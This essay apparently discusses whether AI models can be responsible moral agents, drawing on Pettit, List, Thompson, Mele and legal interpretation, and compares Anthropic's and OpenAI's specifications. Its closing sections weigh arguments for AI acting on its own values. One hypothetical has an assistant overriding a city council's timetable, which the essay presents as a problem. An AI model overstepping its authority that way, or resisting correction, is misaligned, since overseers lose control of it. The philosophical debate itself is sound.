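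Pettit's answer, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, is that corporations are conversable agents, which means that people can reason with them. A customer can tell a company that it is breaking a promise, and the company can admit it, dispute it or put it right. She doesn't need to know which directors voted for the promise, and the company remains bound by it after they have all retired. Pettit (2023) also counts the states that govern societies as group agents.

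This answer is compatible with Moen's point about prediction, since anyone trying to forecast a close board vote should study the directors. But people also need to make agreements with organisations and hold them to account, and for those purposes an organisation's own commitments matter more than its members' private opinions. It may then make little practical difference whether we call the organisation a real agent or a fiction that everybody has good reason to maintain.

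Moen's objection applies less well to a trained model. The annotators don't help write the model's replies, so nobody could predict its answer to a new question by studying how they would vote on it. But the model's values may be fictional in a different way, because developers train it to play the character of an assistant, and an actor who plays Hamlet speaks of revenge without wanting any. Even if the character has values, they may not guide what the model does when it isn't talking about them.

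### Three conditions for holding an agent responsible

In a 2007 article, Pettit set out three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice in which it could do something good or bad, have the understanding and evidence to judge which option is better, and have enough control to choose on the basis of that judgment. List uses similar conditions and gives examples of people who fail to meet them. Someone can't judge her options properly if others have kept the relevant facts from her, and someone acting under a compulsion can't act on her judgment.

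Suppose the sick woman puts her question to three assistants. The first is fixed to poll results, so it looks up what most people said an assistant should do about survival figures and does that. Its reply could help or harm her, but it doesn't judge the options, because it represents only how many people favoured each one. It also has no control in Pettit's sense, because it would give the majority's answer even if she told it something that made that answer plainly cruel in her case.

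The second assistant learned from pooled rewards, as in RLHF. It can take account of what she says, and its replies may show a good grasp of honesty and kindness. But it is hard to tell whether it judges a reply to be good or only predicts that raters would like it, because both lead to the same reply on most questions. The replies differ where raters make predictable mistakes, such as preferring a confident answer to an accurate one. Training for a high score favours the confident answer in such cases, so if a model still gave the accurate one, that would be some evidence that it cares about accuracy.

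Asking the second assistant for its reasons wouldn't settle the matter. It learned from a score that was a compromise among people with different reasons, and the score didn't include a reason. The assistant can write a persuasive justification for its reply, but that justification may have played no part in producing the reply. Pettit's third condition requires the judgment to affect the choice. Zhou and Ackerman found that models work no harder for outcomes they say they prefer, which is a reason not to assume that this condition is met.

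The third assistant revises its principles when they conflict. Suppose it has the public's principles about being helpful and not being scary, and a user asks for a ghost story. A simple program could resolve the conflict by dropping whichever principle got fewer votes. That would restore consistency, but the program would be following a rule about votes without judging anything.

A better assistant would ask what the principle against scary replies is for. It might conclude that the principle protects people from being frightened against their will, so it doesn't apply to someone who asks for a fright. It could then recommend a horror film to the next user who wants one and still refuse to help a teenager terrify his little sister. This comes much closer to Pettit's second condition, because the assistant has to understand a principle's purpose to revise it this way.

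The third condition also requires the revision to last. If the assistant works out a better principle in one conversation and starts the next without it, its judgment affects only that conversation. The assistant could store the revision in memory, or its developer could train the revision into the next model. In the second case, the developer decides which revisions survive and so shares control over the assistant's principles.

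### The case for responsible machines

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the whole company was sloppy about safety, but the courts did not hold anyone as responsible as the harm seemed to warrant. List, who takes the case from Pettit, calls this a responsibility gap. Blaming the company as well as its staff would help close it.

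List expects AI systems to create similar responsibility gaps. The designers, owners and regulators of a driverless car might all take reasonable care, and the car might still kill somebody through a decision that would be blameworthy in a human driver. But a gap doesn't prove that the machine is responsible. A hurricane can do enormous damage without being to blame, so anyone who holds the machine responsible must first show that it meets the conditions for responsibility.

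List thinks a machine could meet these conditions. Some companies already do, and if an organisation of people can make moral judgments and act on them, there is no obvious reason why an electronic system couldn't. The argument shows only that being made of silicon doesn't disqualify a machine. List didn't claim in 2021 that any existing AI system met the conditions.

List also proposes that, for high-stakes uses such as medicine and driving, regulators should allow an autonomous system only if it is fit to be held responsible or if legal representatives take full responsibility for it. Where neither is realistic, owners could be liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault. These arrangements would stop a company from avoiding responsibility by blaming its algorithm.

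According to List, programmers can build moral judgment into a machine in two ways, by writing moral constraints in code or by training the machine on many examples of good decisions. Coded constraints make it easier to check in advance that the system will comply, but nobody has managed to write down all of morality. Training can capture more of what people actually judge, but it makes the system harder to check. Methods that learn from pooled opinions have the same trade-off, and their examples may also conflict.

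### Guilt without anyone to feel it

Thompson (2018), in *The Moral Agency of Group Agents*, thinks Pettit is mistaken to leave emotions out of his conditions. Thompson draws on the view that blame, guilt and indignation are part of holding someone responsible. When a man lets down a friend, he learns from her resentment that he has done wrong. His guilt shows that he understands, and his apology helps restore their relationship. Emotions like these help people reach a shared understanding of what they owe one another.

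Thompson argues that groups of the kind List and Pettit describe can't have emotions such as guilt. A group can infer a belief of its own from what its members accept because the objects of belief are propositions, such as "the guard would work", which have logical connections to each other. The object of guilt is the person one has wronged, and nothing follows logically from a person, so the group has no comparable way to derive guilt of its own from its members' attitudes.

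The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has suggested that members can jointly commit themselves to feeling guilty as a body. Thompson reports that another philosopher, Mikko Salmela, replied that this gives people a rule about what to feel, but people can't produce a feeling just by agreeing to have it. List and Pettit prefer to define group emotions by the function they serve. By that definition, a company that admitted a wrong, compensated its victims and changed its procedures would have something that works like guilt, whether or not it felt anything.

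Thompson's argument about inference doesn't apply directly to a trained model, because a model doesn't logically derive its states from its annotators' attitudes. Training could in principle produce a state directed at a particular person. But if moral agency requires emotions, someone would have to show that a model has them. Anthropic's early models answered "hey" with an apology, which suggests that a model's words are poor evidence of emotion.

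The functional definition is a more useful test. To meet it, an assistant that had given the woman false survival figures would have to recognise that it had wronged her, correct the figures and be more careful with the next patient. An assistant that forgets her when the conversation ends can do little of this. Some people seem to feel no guilt either, and philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are fully responsible for what they do. List and Pettit note that psychopaths resemble group agents. An unfeeling assistant might therefore be able to judge and act well without being a suitable target for blame.

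### Values that somebody else chose

Another objection is that an AI system can't be responsible for acting on values that its designers gave it. List answers by comparing designers to parents, who are not normally responsible for what their adult children do. People who design, authorise or operate a system are responsible for their own part in what it does, but that doesn't make all of its actions theirs.

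The comparison with parents has limits. Unlike parents, a developer can train a model many times, test each version on the same questions and keep the one that gives the answers the developer wants. A thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele is a closer parallel. A goddess assembles a fertilised egg so precisely that the person it grows into will perform a particular act thirty years later. He is sane and acts on values he has thought about, but many people still hesitate to blame him.

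Some philosophers hold that responsibility depends only on how an agent works now, including whether it can recognise and respond to reasons. Others hold that its history matters too, so an act isn't fully the agent's own if somebody else planted the values behind it in order to produce that act. On the second view, a developer's responsibility depends partly on how precisely it specified the behaviour. If a company trains an assistant to refuse one kind of request, the refusal is mostly the company's. The company's share is smaller if the assistant weighs several values in a case nobody foresaw and reaches a verdict nobody planned, though List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer.

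An agent built from the public's values still has a designer. In Mele's story, the goddess could have chosen the man's character by holding a vote among his future neighbours. He would have had no more say in it than he does in the original story, and she would still have assembled it.

### Interpretation as the missing step

Mele's case suggests looking at what a system does with the values it receives. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares an AI model to a judge, who also works with material that other people produced. A judge with a new case looks for a pattern in earlier decisions and extends it. A model's training data corresponds to those decisions. Often more than one pattern fits, so the judge has to choose by asking which is more just or makes better policy. She gives her reasons, and her decision becomes part of the material for the next case.

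The paper draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who discussed an English case about a mother who wasn't at the scene of her family's road accident but suffered severe shock when she saw them in hospital a couple of hours later. Earlier courts had compensated people who saw an accident happen or came upon it soon afterwards. Those decisions fit both a rule that covers only people at the scene and a rule that covers any shock a careless driver could have foreseen. Dworkin thought that a judge should adopt whichever reading puts the law as a whole in its best moral light, even if it implies that some old decisions were mistakes.

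An assistant could treat the public's judgments the same way. The majority views among Ana, Ben and Chloe about the survival figures can't all be right. Suppose the developer has also found that people want an assistant to tell a smoker his risk of cancer, a patient the side effects of a drug and an investor her chance of losing everything. The principle that adults are entitled to know facts about their own lives would explain these judgments. The assistant could then conclude that the majority was wrong to think sparing the woman serious harm matters more than her wish to know, and give her the figures.

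Picking the position closest to everyone's judgments would also restore consistency, but it would offer no reason that the woman could dispute. An assistant that interprets would have such a reason, and would have to accept the consequences of its principle in other cases or explain why they differ. Doing this distinguished the company from the spreadsheet, so interpretation may be what Pettit's argument leaves out when applied to a machine.

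Choosing the best interpretation still requires values, and some of them must come from outside the material being interpreted. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* asks "whose values" should guide this choice, for both judges and machines. In a language model, they would come from pretraining and the developer's choices. Models may also interpret the same text differently, as Clifford and colleagues found when two models applied the same principles. Judges disagree too, so this alone doesn't count against the models having values of their own.

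A judge's interpretation of the law can differ from her personal morality, because precedent sometimes requires her to follow decisions she thinks are wrong. Similarly, an assistant that interpreted the public's judgments might have an independent view about what they imply without having one about what is right. To find out whether it had both, one could ask it to criticise the judgments it applies and see whether its criticisms are consistent across cases.

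### What two developers want

Anthropic's 2026 constitution describes something closer to a moral agent than to a summary of public opinion. In its announcement, Anthropic says its central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", skilled at handling moral uncertainty and disagreement. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to judge well in new situations. The Decoder quotes the company as saying it wrote the document "primarily for Claude". Giving a system reasons makes sense only if it can respond to them, so Anthropic is treating Claude as something like Pettit's conversable agent, though whether Claude is one depends on how it behaves.

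OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI also asks models to use good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". OpenAI sets the boundaries in the Spec, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

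OpenAI had explained in March that benefiting humanity is its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The October revision doesn't seem to have changed this position much. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old.

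The documents differ more in their starting points than in the everyday behaviour they call for. Under both, a model should be honest, avoid harm and cope with the unexpected. Anthropic's constitution also limits how far Claude may act on its values. For now, Claude is meant to prioritise not undermining human oversight, even over its other ethical commitments, because training may have left it with flaws it can't detect. OpenAI can't avoid moral decisions, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm before a model can minimise it, and whose intent prevails when a developer and a user want different things.

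Neither document guarantees the result. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise its principles. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because several considerations all point to the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Such examples don't show which consideration should give way when two conflict.

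### Whether an AI should have its own values

One reason to want an AI with its own values is that pooled opinions don't cover every case. In the cases they miss, an AI without values it can apply and explain may give an answer that depends on a random draw during training or the wording of the question.

Another reason is that an assistant whose only value is faithfulness will serve a cruel employer as well as a kind one, unless a rule forbids what the employer wants. Clerks and soldiers have sometimes prevented atrocities by refusing to take part. If machines take over their work, that protection disappears unless the machines can refuse too.

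The main argument on the other side is about legitimacy. Suppose an assistant concludes, after careful thought, that a city should close more streets to cars, and starts lowering the barriers for longer than the council's timetable allows. Even if it is right about the streets, residents can object that nobody gave it the authority to decide and that they can't vote it out. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that people have long thought about this problem in connection with judges. Courts need enough power to do their job, and that power lets them decide against the public's wishes.

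Legal systems deal with this partly by having judges publish their reasons, letting higher courts overturn their decisions, and letting legislatures change the law. A developer could copy some of this by having an assistant record its reasons in important cases and giving the people affected a way to challenge them. These safeguards depend on the assistant accepting the outcome when a challenge succeeds.

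The risk of error also matters more with a machine. When one judge follows a bad principle, other judges may notice, and she affects only the cases she hears. A single model may hold many thousands of conversations at once, and an error in its values will appear in all of them. A consistent error may be especially hard to notice because it produces no contradictions that would reveal it. If confidence in its own values also makes the model resist correction, its coherence makes the problem worse.

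These arguments allow for a system that has values but accepts limits on how it acts on them. An official may think a policy is wrong, tell her superiors and refuse to carry out the worst of it, without falsifying records or sabotaging the people who replace her. An assistant at the barriers could likewise tell the council that its timetable is unfair to disabled drivers and keep following it until the council decides. This reduces the damage from mistaken values and lets good ones influence policy, but if the assistant is right and the council ignores it, disabled drivers will still find the street closed.
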